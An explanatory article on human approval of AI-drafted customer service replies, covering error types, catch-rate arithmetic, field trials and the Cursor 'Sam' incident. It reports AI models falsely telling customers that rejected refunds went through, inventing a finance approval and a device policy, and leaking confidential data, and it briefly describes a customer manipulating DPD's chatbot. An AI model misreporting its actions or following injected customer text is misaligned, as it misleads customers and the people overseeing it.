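# Human review of AI replies in customer service and the problem of automation complacency

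## How AI assistants work in customer service

Customer service workers answer a company's customers by chat, email and telephone. Since about 2023, many companies have added bots that help these workers or respond to customers before they do. These bots are AI systems built on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A bot can draft replies for a worker to approve, or it can answer customers itself. Requiring approval can stop a bad reply before it does harm, but only if the worker really checks it. People who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to check it less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, which researchers call automation complacency.

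### From the customer's message to the reply

Suppose a customer asks an online clothes shop to refund her $120 coat because a seam has split. The coat arrived 40 days ago, but the shop gives refunds for only 30 days. After that, its policy allows a goodwill credit of up to $20, and anything larger needs approval from the finance department.

The language model starts with no record of this customer or her coat. Each time it runs, other software has to supply everything as one long text, including instructions from the company. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a public test for customer service bots, the instructions state the model's role, tell it to follow the policy and include the policy itself. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces such a policy for a retailer. The bot must identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer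 has already supplied a user ID. Before it cancels, modifies, returns or exchanges anything, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It must not make up information or procedures, and it should transfer the customer to a person only when the request is outside what it can do.

The text also contains the conversation so far and a list of tools, the operations the bot can call in the company's systems. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) describes a typical retail set, with which the bot can find a customer by email, fetch an order, cancel a pending order, change an address, return items from a delivered order, or transfer the customer to a person with a summary of the problem. A tool's description can also include rules. For example, in this set, the refund for a cancelled order is immediate if it goes to a gift card and takes five to seven business days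 otherwise.

From all this the model writes either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a short structured command that the surrounding software carries out. After a tool call, the software adds the result to the text and runs the model again, so the coat request takes several rounds. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) sets out the sequence for a return: confirm who the customer is, inspect the order, check whether it is eligible, process the return, and only then report the return number that the system gave back. If the order is not eligible, the process stops there and the records stay unchanged. The look-up shows that the coat was delivered 40 days ago, so a correct reply declines the $120 and either offers the $20 credit or says that a larger sum would need approval from finance.

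Most of these steps only read data. The few that change it matter far more, because a bot can repeat a bad look-up but cannot easily take back a refund. *SABER* (2025) analysed bots' runs on simulated airline and retail tasks and found that, on the retail tasks, each additional deviation in the record-changing steps cut the odds of success by 87% to 96%, depending on the model.

### The same request in three modes

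In suggestion mode, the bot drafts a reply, and a worker sends, edits or replaces it before anything reaches the customer. The draft appears next to the order details. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's tool, in which one click sends the suggestion unchanged. Workers need no special authority to stop a wrong reply, because they can write something else. They must enter any refund separately, and sometimes someone else has to agree. Alibaba's workers, for example, may need to contact the seller or get approval through back-end systems. If a worker sends a draft that reads "I have refunded your $120" without entering the refund, the customer receives a false assurance and no refund.

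In supervised autonomy, the bot replies directly to the customer while a worker watches and can take over. The customer sees each reply as soon as the bot produces it, but the worker may see it at the same moment, later, or never. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 trial at Alibaba in which each of the bot's chats had a designated worker who was also handling other customers. A monitoring algorithm flagged chats that seemed to be going wrong and passed them to the worker, a handover known in the trade as escalation. A worker who takes over can correct a wrong promise but cannot unsend it. If the bot has a refund tool, the worker may have only seconds to step in between the customer's "yes" and the tool call.

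In autonomous mode, the customer is the first person to read the bot's reply and may be the only one. The bot can issue any refund or credit its tools allow, so software has to enforce the limits, for example a payment system that rejects any credit above $20. The bot may still pass a case to a person. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) describes a product from the software company ServiceNow that escalates when its confidence in its reading of the customer's intent falls below a threshold, typically around 60%. This rule catches requests the bot cannot classify, but it would miss the split seam case, because a refund request is easy to recognise even when the bot gets the refund wrong.

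Wulf and colleagues studied products from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow and distinguished six arrangements. Two are forms of suggestion mode: in one, the worker leads and the bot supplies information, and in the other, the bot prepares a complete answer that a person must approve. A third matches supervised autonomy. Two more are forms of autonomous mode, one with escalation and one without. The sixth is a mixture, in which the software runs by itself up to a fixed step that only a person can perform, as when a shop's bot answers customers alone but sends every refund above $20 to finance. Wulf and colleagues reserve the term "human in the loop" for bots that bring in a person when their confidence is low. Other writers use it more broadly for any arrangement in which a person can change the outcome before it takes effect, and suggestion mode is the strictest form of this.

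### What can go wrong

A bot's errors fall into four kinds: false statements, wrong actions, breaches of policy and misjudged tone. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives recent examples of most of them. The benchmark tested 19 current models in October 2026 on 41 tasks in simulated companies, including six tasks at the support desk of an online shop. No person reviewed the models' actions beforehand, although the test software blocked every change. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation. Each task contained something that could lead a model into misconduct, so that figure is not the error rate of a live bot.

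False statements were the most common failure, occurring in 290 runs. Typically, the system rejected a change and the model then told the customer or a colleague that it had gone through. One model told a customer that finance had approved a full refund, although no record showed an approval and the model had never contacted finance. A fluent but false statement by a language model is called a confabulation. In the coat case, it might be "our guarantee covers seams for 90 days", from a shop that has no such guarantee. The model produces likely text, and a clothes shop is likely to have a guarantee on seams.

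A wrong action is a change to the records that the bot should not have made. For example, the bot might process a return for the wrong coat or credit a different person with a similar name. For this reason, Sadon and colleagues built one task around two customer accounts that look alike.

A bot breaches policy when it does something the company's rules forbid, even if everything it wrote is true and every action went through as intended. Paying the full $120 on day 40 is one example, and disclosing confidential information is another. In one task, 12 of the 19 models gave a customer the company's confidential rating of the risk of losing that customer's business.

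A bot's reply can have the right content but misjudge the tone. For example, "Great news!" is a poor way to open an offer of $20 to someone who has asked for $120. In Wang and colleagues' trial, customers rated chats that the bot finished alone 0.86 points lower, on a five-point scale, than comparable chats that workers handled. There was no detectable difference in how often customers came back about the same problem. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the bot's style of communication, though a general dislike of bots would also explain them.

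Customers can always judge the tone of a reply, but they usually lack the means to judge other kinds of error because they see only the messages. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test that simulates customers, likewise hides from them the bot's policy, the results of its tool calls and the correct outcome. If the bot falsely writes that a refund is on its way, a customer who expects to wait a week has no reason to doubt it before then. A wrong refusal can stay hidden for good, since a customer who accepts that the 30 days are over will not find out about the $20 credit. Customers also have little reason to report errors in their favour. Sometimes the error harms someone outside the conversation, like the stranger whose account the bot changed. Customers do catch some errors, such as a wrong order number or an answer that contradicts the policy on the shop's website.

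### How companies measure the service

Companies judge customer service mainly by numbers their systems already collect, such as chat duration, customer ratings and repeat contacts. Customers can rate a chat after it ends, usually from one to five. Companies count a repeat contact when a customer comes back about the same issue within a set number of days, and they take it as a sign that the issue was not resolved. In the data that Ni and colleagues analysed, the average chat lasted 466 seconds, customers rated about 15% of chats, and 38% of chats led to another contact within three days. Wang and colleagues found a repeat contact rate of 43% using a seven-day window.

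A wrong answer can shorten a chat and raise its rating. Falsely telling a customer "Your refund is on its way" ends the chat faster than explaining why there will be no refund, and will probably earn a better rating. Customers rate the chat as soon as it ends, before they can discover that no money has arrived, and five chats in six go unrated.

Repeat contact comes closest to counting errors, but it misses many of them and includes contacts that errors didn't cause. The shorter, three-day window misses a customer who was falsely promised a refund in five to seven business days, because that customer won't complain until the refund is overdue. Customers who believe a wrong refusal never complain. People also return after correct answers because they dislike them or because a parcel is still late. Workers without AI help handled most of the chats behind the 38% figure, so it cannot serve as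 an error rate for bots.

Newer measures can also miss false answers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank evaluates its bot in live service. One measure is the self-service rate, the share of sessions in which customers completed their case without asking for a person. The other comes from a survey of how willing customers are to recommend the service. A customer who believes a false answer has no reason to ask for a person, so the session can count as a success.

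Counting wrong answers directly requires knowing the right ones. *τ-bench*, a test from 2024, compares the shop's database at the end of a conversation with the correct state, which is written down beforehand. A live service desk has no correct state defined in advance, so a person or another model has to check a sample of chats against the order records and the policy. Nubank uses a model to check for specific faults, such as a failure to reissue a card, so that model's mistakes affect the count.

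### How widely companies use each mode in 2026

Companies now use all three modes with customers. Alibaba gave its drafting tool to all the workers on its service desk in February 2024 and extended its supervised bot to them that September. At the time of the trial, two years ago, fewer than 10% of chats were standard enough for the supervised bot. Nubank's busiest chat support bot in Brazil works with customers directly and can transfer them to a person. Alcobaça and colleagues also name Airbnb and Amazon among the companies with customer service bots. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has had one since 2024.

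Surveys show that adoption varies widely between industries. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 74% of financial firms had AI customer support at pilot stage or beyond. The share was 82% among young technology-based firms and 67% among established institutions. This category could include all three modes. Of the firms, 52% used systems that can carry out tasks by themselves somewhere in the business, and more than half of those were still running pilots.

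Across the whole US economy, the numbers are much lower. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), drawing on a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. Customer service is one of the 15 functions that Grundy and Breaux list in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), but it is not among the three most common. Of the firms that use AI, 41% used it for information technology, the third most common function, so at most about 7% of all US firms used AI for customer service.

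Customers also don't necessarily use the chatbots that companies offer. The consultancy Gartner (2026) reported in July that use of company chatbots had not changed measurably since 2022, while use of outside AI tools during service interactions had nearly doubled in a year.

None of these figures shows how common each mode is. The closest evidence is in the Census data, where 66% of the firms that use AI use it only to augment tasks. That is consistent with AI drafting for workers more often than it answers customers alone, but the data cover every business function, and customer service may well differ.

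## Why approval by a person should make a bot safer

Suggestion mode should make a bot safer because a person reads each draft and can stop the bot's mistakes. Companies already build AI systems around human intervention in many other lines of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, in which 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before an intervention.

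Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The bot makes errors that customers cannot detect.
2. A worker can recognise those errors.
3. The worker looks at each draft.
4. The worker has the time and the authority to change it.
5. The harm that review avoids is greater than its cost, including the harm from any errors it adds.

If all of these conditions hold for the same draft, a bot with a reviewer does less harm than the same bot alone. A wrong answer about refunds will get past an expert who is too rushed to read it, or a careful reader who has never seen the refund policy.

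### The test case: Cursor's bot "Sam"

In April 2025, Cursor, an AI coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, kept logging users out when they switched devices. One user wrote to customer support and got an email signed "Sam", which called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue*. The email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*. Sam was a bot operating autonomously, and it had made up the policy.

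The customer posted the answer on Reddit, where other users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Cursor took three hours to respond. Its cofounder Michael Truell then wrote that customers were "free to use Cursor on multiple machines" and that the company was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. The bot gave several customers the false policy, according to a New York Times report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*.

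eWeek reported that Cursor later fixed the logouts, refunded affected users and began to label replies written by AI. A label gives customers a reason to be suspicious but no way to check the answer.

### What a reviewer would have needed to know

Sam's reply looked fine. It addressed the question, and many software companies do limit the number of devices. To see that it was wrong, a reviewer needed to know either that Cursor had no such rule or that a software fault was causing the logouts.

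The rule was hard to check because Cursor doesn't seem to have written down its device policy. In a thread on the company's forum, *2nd Computer on PRO license?*, a reply on Cursor's behalf allowed a second computer, up to a limit on simultaneous logins. A request for a clear statement of the policy got the answer "I don't believe this is explicitly written anywhere". Other replies were stricter. One, in *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, warned that the system might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log one device out. Another, in *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, told a customer with this problem that it was "true you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time".

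Those answers are closer to Sam's invention than to Truell's correction. Some may have been given after Sam's email, but they suggest that a reviewer who asked a colleague could have got the wrong answer. The reviewer might then have changed "one device per subscription" to "one device at a time" and sent the email.

The fault was easier to identify in another thread, *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In*, where users compared versions of the program. They found that a single login opened more than ten sessions in version 0.48.9 but only one in version 0.48.7, which explained why other devices lost their connection. A reviewer who could ask an engineer might have learned this quickly. A reviewer might also have noticed that many customers had started reporting the same problem within about a week, a pattern a bot cannot detect if its software gives it one conversation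 at a time.

Perhaps the most realistic safeguard is a worker's doubt, which requires less knowledge than either fact. Support workers expect to hear about a new login rule before customers do, so a worker might have wondered why nobody had mentioned this one. That doubt would not prove the draft false, but it would be reason enough to hold the email and ask. Even a three-hour delay would have harmed Cursor much less than what followed. Approval would probably have worked with a well-informed employee who had time to question the draft, but a contractor with a full inbox and a search box would quite possibly have let the reply through.

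### Who can recognise the error

The safest of the five premises is that customers cannot detect many of the bot's errors, but Cursor's users show its limits. They were programmers, and some of them traced the fault themselves. Tracing it took several people comparing notes in public, though, and the woman with the split coat seam has nobody to compare notes with. Other Cursor customers believed the rule and left in the meantime, so customers are a poor substitute for paid reviewers.

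Workers have the advantage of being able to consult the records, the policy and each other. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests how much this access matters, although its reviewer was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model checked AI drafts, some with planted errors, against companies' financial statements. When it could look up only one line, it caught a third of the errors, even though it picked the faulty line about twice as often as chance. With nine lookups it caught them all. This is a favourable case, because a financial statement gives a definite answer and Cursor's unwritten policy did not. A worker who reads only the draft is even worse off, because they can judge only whether it sounds right, and language models are very good at producing text that does.

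Human reviewers can do well when errors are visible. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks like nonsense. The same review notes that omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A reply that correctly refuses the $120 refund but leaves out the $20 credit contains no false statement for a worker to catch.

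*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports that clinicians used 132 of 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients and discarded the rest. The used drafts had 0.27 errors each on average, and the discarded drafts had 0.69. The used drafts were less likely to greet the patient by the wrong name or include another patient's data, but slightly more likely to miss that a case needed urgent attention or to apply the wrong clinical guideline. The evidence for those slight increases is weak, because the largest was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 used drafts, and an automated checker counted the errors.

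A worker can make a bot safer without being more accurate than it. Someone who would get 10% of replies wrong when writing alone can still catch half the errors of a bot that gets 5% wrong, provided the two tend to get different replies wrong. The best objection to human review, that workers also make mistakes, is strongest when the worker and the bot get the same replies wrong. If the shop's returns page is out of date, for example, the bot will draft from it and the worker will approve the draft after checking it against the same page. Cursor's forum replies suggest that its staff and its bot could have shared a mistake in this way.

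### Looking at the draft, with time to change it

In suggestion mode, a worker must act before a reply goes out, but the act can be a single click. In a simulation summarised in PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to correct the errors adequately. The catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that a reviewer notices and corrects, was therefore only about 25% to 35%. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

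No real patient was at risk, which may have made the physicians careless, but they also knew that researchers would look at their edits. More than one draft in five contained an error. Customer service workers may see errors far less often, and people tend to check less when a system is usually right.

Even a conscientious worker needs enough time to check each draft. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how organisations can govern AI output, expresses this constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. Suppose ten workers each have seven hours a day for review, and checking a draft against the order and the policy takes a minute. They can properly review 4,200 drafts a day. If 6,000 arrive, the workers have an average of 42 seconds for each, so they will skip some look-ups or leave some drafts unchecked.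 The company's records may not show this, because a worker still approves every reply.

*Flow-by-Flow* argues that hiring more reviewers cannot keep pace with the growth of AI output. It also cites a similar problem among trained professionals at patent offices. After promotions that gave them less time for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

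Skipping some checks can be sensible. *Queue & AI* (2026) models mathematically how time spent on one draft lengthens the wait for everyone else. In the model, the reviewer checks a draft only if its perceived risk exceeds a threshold, which rises as the desk gets busier. But a risky draft can look safe. Sam's reply looked like a routine answer to a routine question, and would have been among the first that a busy reviewer approved without checking. Checking it would also have taken far longer than average, since the only way to verify the answer may have been to wait for an engineer.

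A company also cannot work out how much review its bot needs from the bot's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work, and the other needed them to review 29.6%.

The authority this premise requires is harder to provide than it looks. A worker who doubted Sam's reply would have needed the power to replace it, permission to leave a customer waiting, someone in engineering who would answer, and the freedom to admit a fault that the company had not yet acknowledged.

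### What else approval adds

Besides correcting single replies, approval can also stop a fault from spreading. A bot that gets a policy wrong may repeat the error to everyone who asks, as Sam did to several customers, and a large service desk could send thousands of copies in a day. With approval, a worker has to approve each copy before it goes out. If workers catch only 30% of such drafts, the chance that ten in a row get through is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. On average, just over two copies go out before a worker catches one.

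This calculation assumes that each worker has the same independent chance of noticing the fault. That is optimistic, because if one worker misses it, the next will probably miss it for the same reason. After the first catch, the copies stop if the worker reports the fault and someone corrects the bot, but if the worker only fixes the draft, 70% of the later copies still reach customers.

Requiring approval can also let a person block actions that are hard to reverse, such as refunds, though it adds some delay. A fixed limit in the payment software is a cheaper way to block some of these actions, but it can't catch a $15 credit that is about to go to the wrong customer.

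Approval should also help when customers set out to manipulate the bot. Fisher recounts how one customer got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how terrible DPD was. This can happen because a language model receives the customer's words in the same text as the company's instructions, and may follow the customer's instead. A worker would very likely have rejected that poem. Fraudsters were tricking customer service staff long before there were bots, but when a worker has to approve the bot's replies, a trick has to work on both.

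Finally, reviewers' corrections can help the company improve the bot, because each one pairs a wrong draft with a better reply in a real case. But the company learns only about the errors its reviewers notice, a point *Flow-by-Flow* makes about institutions in general. If the bot gets 10 replies in 1,000 wrong and reviewers catch three, the recorded error rate is 0.3%, when the true rate is 1%. The company may then conclude that the bot hardly needs checking. The problem is worse when errors are subtle, because the corrections used to improve the bot will mostly concern obvious ones.

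### When review removes more errors than it adds

A reviewer can also make a good draft worse. In the coat case, a worker might remember an older 45-day rule and change a correct refusal into a promise of $120, or might type the wrong amount. Whether review reduces the number of wrong replies depends on three quantities:

- e, the share of the bot's drafts that are wrong
- d, the catch rate
- f, the share of good drafts that the reviewer spoils

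Wrong replies reach customers in two ways. A share e of the drafts is wrong, and the reviewer misses a share 1 − d of those, which gives e(1 − d). The remaining share, 1 − e, is good, and the reviewer spoils a share f of it, which gives (1 − e)f. The total share of wrong replies sent is therefore

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

Without review, the share of wrong replies would be e. Subtracting the share with review from e leaves e·d − (1 − e)f, so review reduces errors only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)f. This means the reviewer has to fix more drafts than they spoil. A wrong draft counts as caught only if the reviewer replaces it with a correct reply.

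Here are two cases with invented numbers. In both, the reviewer spoils 0.5% of good drafts.

| Per 1,000 replies | Weaker bot, attentive reviewer (e = 5%, d = 80%) | Better bot, less attentive reviewer (e = 1%, d = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong drafts the reviewer corrects | 40 | 3 |
| Wrong drafts the reviewer misses | 10 | 7 |
| Good drafts the reviewer spoils | about 5 | about 5 |
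| Wrong replies sent with review | about 15 | about 12 |
| Wrong replies sent without review | 50 | 10 |

Review removes 70% of the weaker bot's errors, but with the better bot it increases errors by about two per 1,000 replies. The company would find it hard to notice that increase, and the reviewers could point to three real errors they had caught.

The condition also gives the lowest catch rate at which review breaks even, (1 − e)f/e. With f at 0.5%, a reviewer has to catch 9.5% of the errors if the bot is wrong 5% of the time, and 49.5% if it is wrong 1% of the time. At an error rate of 0.5%, the reviewer has to catch 99.5%, and slightly below that, even catching every error is not enough. The reviewer therefore has to catch a larger share of the errors as the bot improves, which is a problem if people check less as that happens.

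The second case depends entirely on f, the quantity that companies are least likely to measure. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of AI systems that write software for clients, offers one estimate, although its reviewer appears to have been a model. A supervisor checked 4,418 replies from a simulated client and asked for revisions to 561. Of those, 46.0% went from wrong to right, 2.9% went from right to wrong, and 7.5% were wrong both before and after. The 2.9% amounts to about 16 spoiled replies. That is 0.4% of all the good drafts if every reply the supervisor left alone was correct, and more if some were wrong. The invented 0.5% is therefore plausible, at least for a reviewer of that kind. Review was still clearly worthwhile in this test, because it corrected about 258 replies and spoiled only about 16.

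Similarly, the physicians in Biro's simulation may have improved the replies overall despite their low catch rate. On average, each corrected at least one of the four faulty drafts, so each would have had to spoil about one of the 14 good drafts to cancel the benefit.

The two rates also tend to move together. A worker who approves every draft neither catches errors nor introduces them, while one who rewrites half the drafts will do more of both. Telling workers to intervene more often may not help unless they also have better information about which drafts are wrong.

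### Weighing errors by how much harm they do

An invented policy does more harm than a misspelled name, but so far every wrong reply has counted the same. Suppose a minor error costs $5, mostly from extra contacts, and a serious one, such as a made-up refund rule, costs $500. Air Canada had to compensate a customer over one such rule. Suppose also that two of the better bot's ten wrong drafts are serious.

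If the reviewer's three catches include both serious errors, review prevents $1,005 of harm. The reviewer also introduces minor errors into about five good drafts, which adds $25 of harm. The net benefit is $980, even though the number of wrong replies rises from 10 to 12. If all three catches are minor errors, review prevents $15 of harm and adds $25. The catch rate is 30% in both cases, so a company that knows only this number cannot tell whether review reduces harm overall.

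Then there is the worker's time. At 20 seconds a draft and $20 an hour, reviewing 1,000 drafts costs about $110. That hardly matters next to $980, but it can reverse the verdict on the weaker bot. If that bot's errors are all trivial, at $2 each, then cutting them from 50 to 15 is worth only $70, and the company spends more on review than the errors would have cost. In general, review pays if

e·d·H > (1 − e)·f·h + c,

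where H is the average harm of the errors that the reviewer catches, h is the average harm of those that the reviewer introduces, and c is the cost of reviewing one reply.

Evidence from healthcare suggests that c can be large. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient-physician conversations, from which researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system also drafted replies to messages that never got one, which gave staff more to read. A customer asking about a parcel needs a simpler answer than a patient with a symptom, so drafts for service workers should be quicker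 to check. But these comparisons are with a person who writes every reply, whereas a bot in autonomous mode uses no worker's time.

A company that wants to know how serious its errors are needs someone to rate them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a workable method from a two-month pilot, in which 31 physicians used an AI system to draft 7,545 clinic notes. For 356 of the notes, the physicians recorded each error and rated it from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do to the patient if nobody corrected it. A service desk could do the same with a sample of drafts to see whether its workers were catching the most harmful errors or only the minor ones. The raters would need more time and better records than the workers had, because they would have to notice errors the workers missed.

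Sam's reply would have been hard to rate beforehand. On its own, it was a wrong answer to a question about logging in, perhaps a two. It did so much damage because it announced a restriction that applied to every customer, and one of them posted it where the others could see it. This is a reason to rate any statement of company policy as serious, however routine the question, and for reviewers to find the policy before sending a draft that tells a customer about one.

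## What trials of AI suggestions with customer service workers found

Three large field trials have measured the effects of giving customer service workers a bot that suggests replies. In all three, workers became faster, and the weaker or newer ones gained the most. On average, customers were at least as satisfied as before. None of the trials measured the catch rate, so they offer little direct evidence on whether workers checked the suggestions. The trials show how often workers followed the suggestions, and Alibaba's records are detailed enough to hint at whether workers checked them.

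### How the trials worked

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, at a company that sells business software to small firms. Customers asked about payroll, taxes or access to their accounts, and a typical chat lasted 40 minutes. An AI tool suggested replies and linked to internal documents, but offered nothing on topics where it had too little training data. It used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with extra training on past chats that gave more weight to the best workers' chats.

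The company introduced the bot mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people could train workers to use it, so members of the same team got it in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare workers who had the bot with those who were still waiting or never got it. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison. A pilot that gave the bot to about 25 randomly chosen workers had similar results. The researchers had no records of the pilot's control group, so they compared those workers with everyone else who lacked the bot.

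Alibaba ran a randomised trial with 5,940 workers, all in their first year. It gave the drafting tool to a random 2,895 of them from January 23 to February 19, 2024, and the other 3,045 worked without it. Most of the chats were about refunds, and workers had nearly three open at a time. The tool worked mainly at the start of a chat, when it suggested one line with a diagnosis, for example that the customer was asking about an exchange, and another with a next step, such as speeding up the exchange.

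The third trial, by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, was at a company that sells prepared meals by subscription. It covered 138 workers and over 250,000 conversations in a year, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. The company gave workers access to the bot on different dates and told them only the day before. Zhang and Narayandas's *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports that workers' experience, speed and workload did not predict when they got access, as one would expect if the timing was random.

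### Speed, ratings and repeat contacts

At the software company, workers with the bot resolved 15% more issues per hour, an increase of 0.30 from 1.97. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of issues resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, but this could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction did not change. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. At the meal company, workers replied 22% faster, and the tone of customers' final messages improved by about 0.45 points on a scale that goes up to 2.

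Workers at Alibaba ignored the tool in most chats, so the effect of having access to it differs from the effect of using it. The effect of access is the difference in results between workers who had the tool, whether or not they used it, and workers who did not have it. The effect of use is the change in results from using suggestions in no chats to using them in every chat. Comparing chats with and without a suggestion would be misleading, because the workers with the lowest ratings used the tool most.

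Ni and colleagues instead divided the effect of access by the increase in use it produced. Access raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on the five-point scale and, in the data on rated chats, raised average use from zero to 22.8%. If the tool affects ratings only when workers use it, the whole gain must come from that use, so the effect of use is 0.042 divided by 0.228, or 0.18 points.

| Outcome at Alibaba | Effect of access | Effect of use |
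|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Chat duration | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Rated chats that got one or two stars | −1.2 percentage points | −5.4 percentage points |
| Repeat contact within three days | no change | no change |

The figures for access are safer than the figures for use, which assume that a suggestion has no effect unless the worker sends it. That assumption may be wrong, since a worker can learn from a suggested diagnosis and then type a reply in their own words. Ni and colleagues found no statistically significant effects among workers who had the tool but never used it. But these workers' ratings rose by an estimated 0.039 points, almost as much as the average for everyone with access, and the estimate is too imprecise to show whether unsent suggestions have an effect.

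Repeat contacts are the closest thing in these trials to a count of errors, and they did not change. Ni and colleagues point out that the tool gave workers no new solutions to offer and no extra authority. The margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points for the effect of having access to the tool, but about 1.8 points for the effect of using it. If using the tool led workers to send ten more wrong replies per 1,000 chats, and every one of those customers came back, the trial would probably have missed the increase.

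Using the tool also led customers to send shorter messages and fewer pictures, and to reply more often with just a word or two of agreement. This saves them effort, but it may also leave the worker with fewer clues that a diagnosis is wrong, such as a mention of a split seam.

### Gains for weaker workers and losses for the best

AI suggestions helped less skilled and newer workers most. At the software company, the least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more issues per hour with the suggestions, and workers with two months of experience who had them did as well as workers with more than six months who didn't. At the meal company, Zhang and Narayandas estimated that a brand new worker would reply about 70% faster with the suggestions.

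The most skilled fifth of workers at the software company resolved no more issues per hour with the bot, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell by small but statistically significant amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the bot may have distracted these workers, or led them to send an adequate suggestion when they could have written something better.

At Alibaba, the estimated differences were much larger. Access to AI suggestions raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of workers by 0.81 points and lowered those of the highest-rated fifth by 0.28. Repeat contacts in the top group rose by 0.9 percentage points.

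The rating figures are probably exaggerated. Ni and colleagues sorted workers by their ratings in the four weeks before the trial, when workers received an average of only about 35 ratings each. Some workers get into the top fifth partly through luck, and their ratings then fall back with or without the tool, an effect called regression to the mean. Comparing them with equally high-rated workers in the control group would remove this problem. But the regression equation Ni and colleagues report lists no separate time trend for each group, and they give ratings before and during the trial only for workers who had the tool. In the lowest fifth, those workers' ratings rose by 0.80 points, almost exactly the estimated effect.

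This problem is less likely to affect the rise in repeat contacts, because workers were not grouped by their repeat contacts. The software company's results also point the same way. A small loss of quality among the best workers is therefore plausible, though the estimate of its size is unreliable.

Ni and colleagues conclude that the tool encouraged Alibaba's top workers to switch between customers more, so careless checking may not be the cause. When these workers used the tool, they spent about 27% more time in other chats, although the evidence for this increase is weak, and their total response time rose by 9%. The delays came mostly after the stage where the tool makes its suggestions. More customers also came back within ten minutes, which suggests that they had left the chat before the worker finished.

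### Where suggestions helped and where they backfired

At the meal company, the value of a suggestion depended on what the customer wanted. When customers asked to cancel their subscriptions, the bot helped workers find out why and offer something else. One customer was leaving because of dietary restrictions, and the bot suggested a plan with low-fat meals.

Repeat complaints were harder. In one case, a customer kept getting the wrong deliveries because of problems at a new fulfilment centre. The bot could find the cause, but neither it nor the worker could fix it, and the customer replied that the credits offered were "not a solution". Harvard Business School AI Institute writes that customer sentiment barely improved in such chats. The estimates in the appendices show more improvement, about 0.26 points for repeat complaints and 0.41 for cancellations, but there were too few clear results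 on repeat complaints to be confident that the bot helped less with them than with other inquiries.

The bot helped workers reply faster, but this bothered some customers who had just failed to make a chatbot understand them. If the worker replied very quickly, these customers suspected they were still talking to a machine, and a slower reply improved their mood. Workers also copied suggestions less often in these chats, by 1.8 percentage points. Zhang and Narayandas could not tell whether the workers had lost confidence in the bot or just wanted to sound human.

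### How often workers followed the suggestions

Workers at the software company followed 38% of the suggestions they received, counting both exact copies and very similar replies they typed themselves. The share grew over time. Workers who followed the fewest suggestions at first started below 20%, and their share rose by more than half within five months. The most skilled workers increased their use as quickly as everyone else, even though the bot did not make them more productive and slightly reduced the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore suggest that some workers may have been relying on the bot too much.

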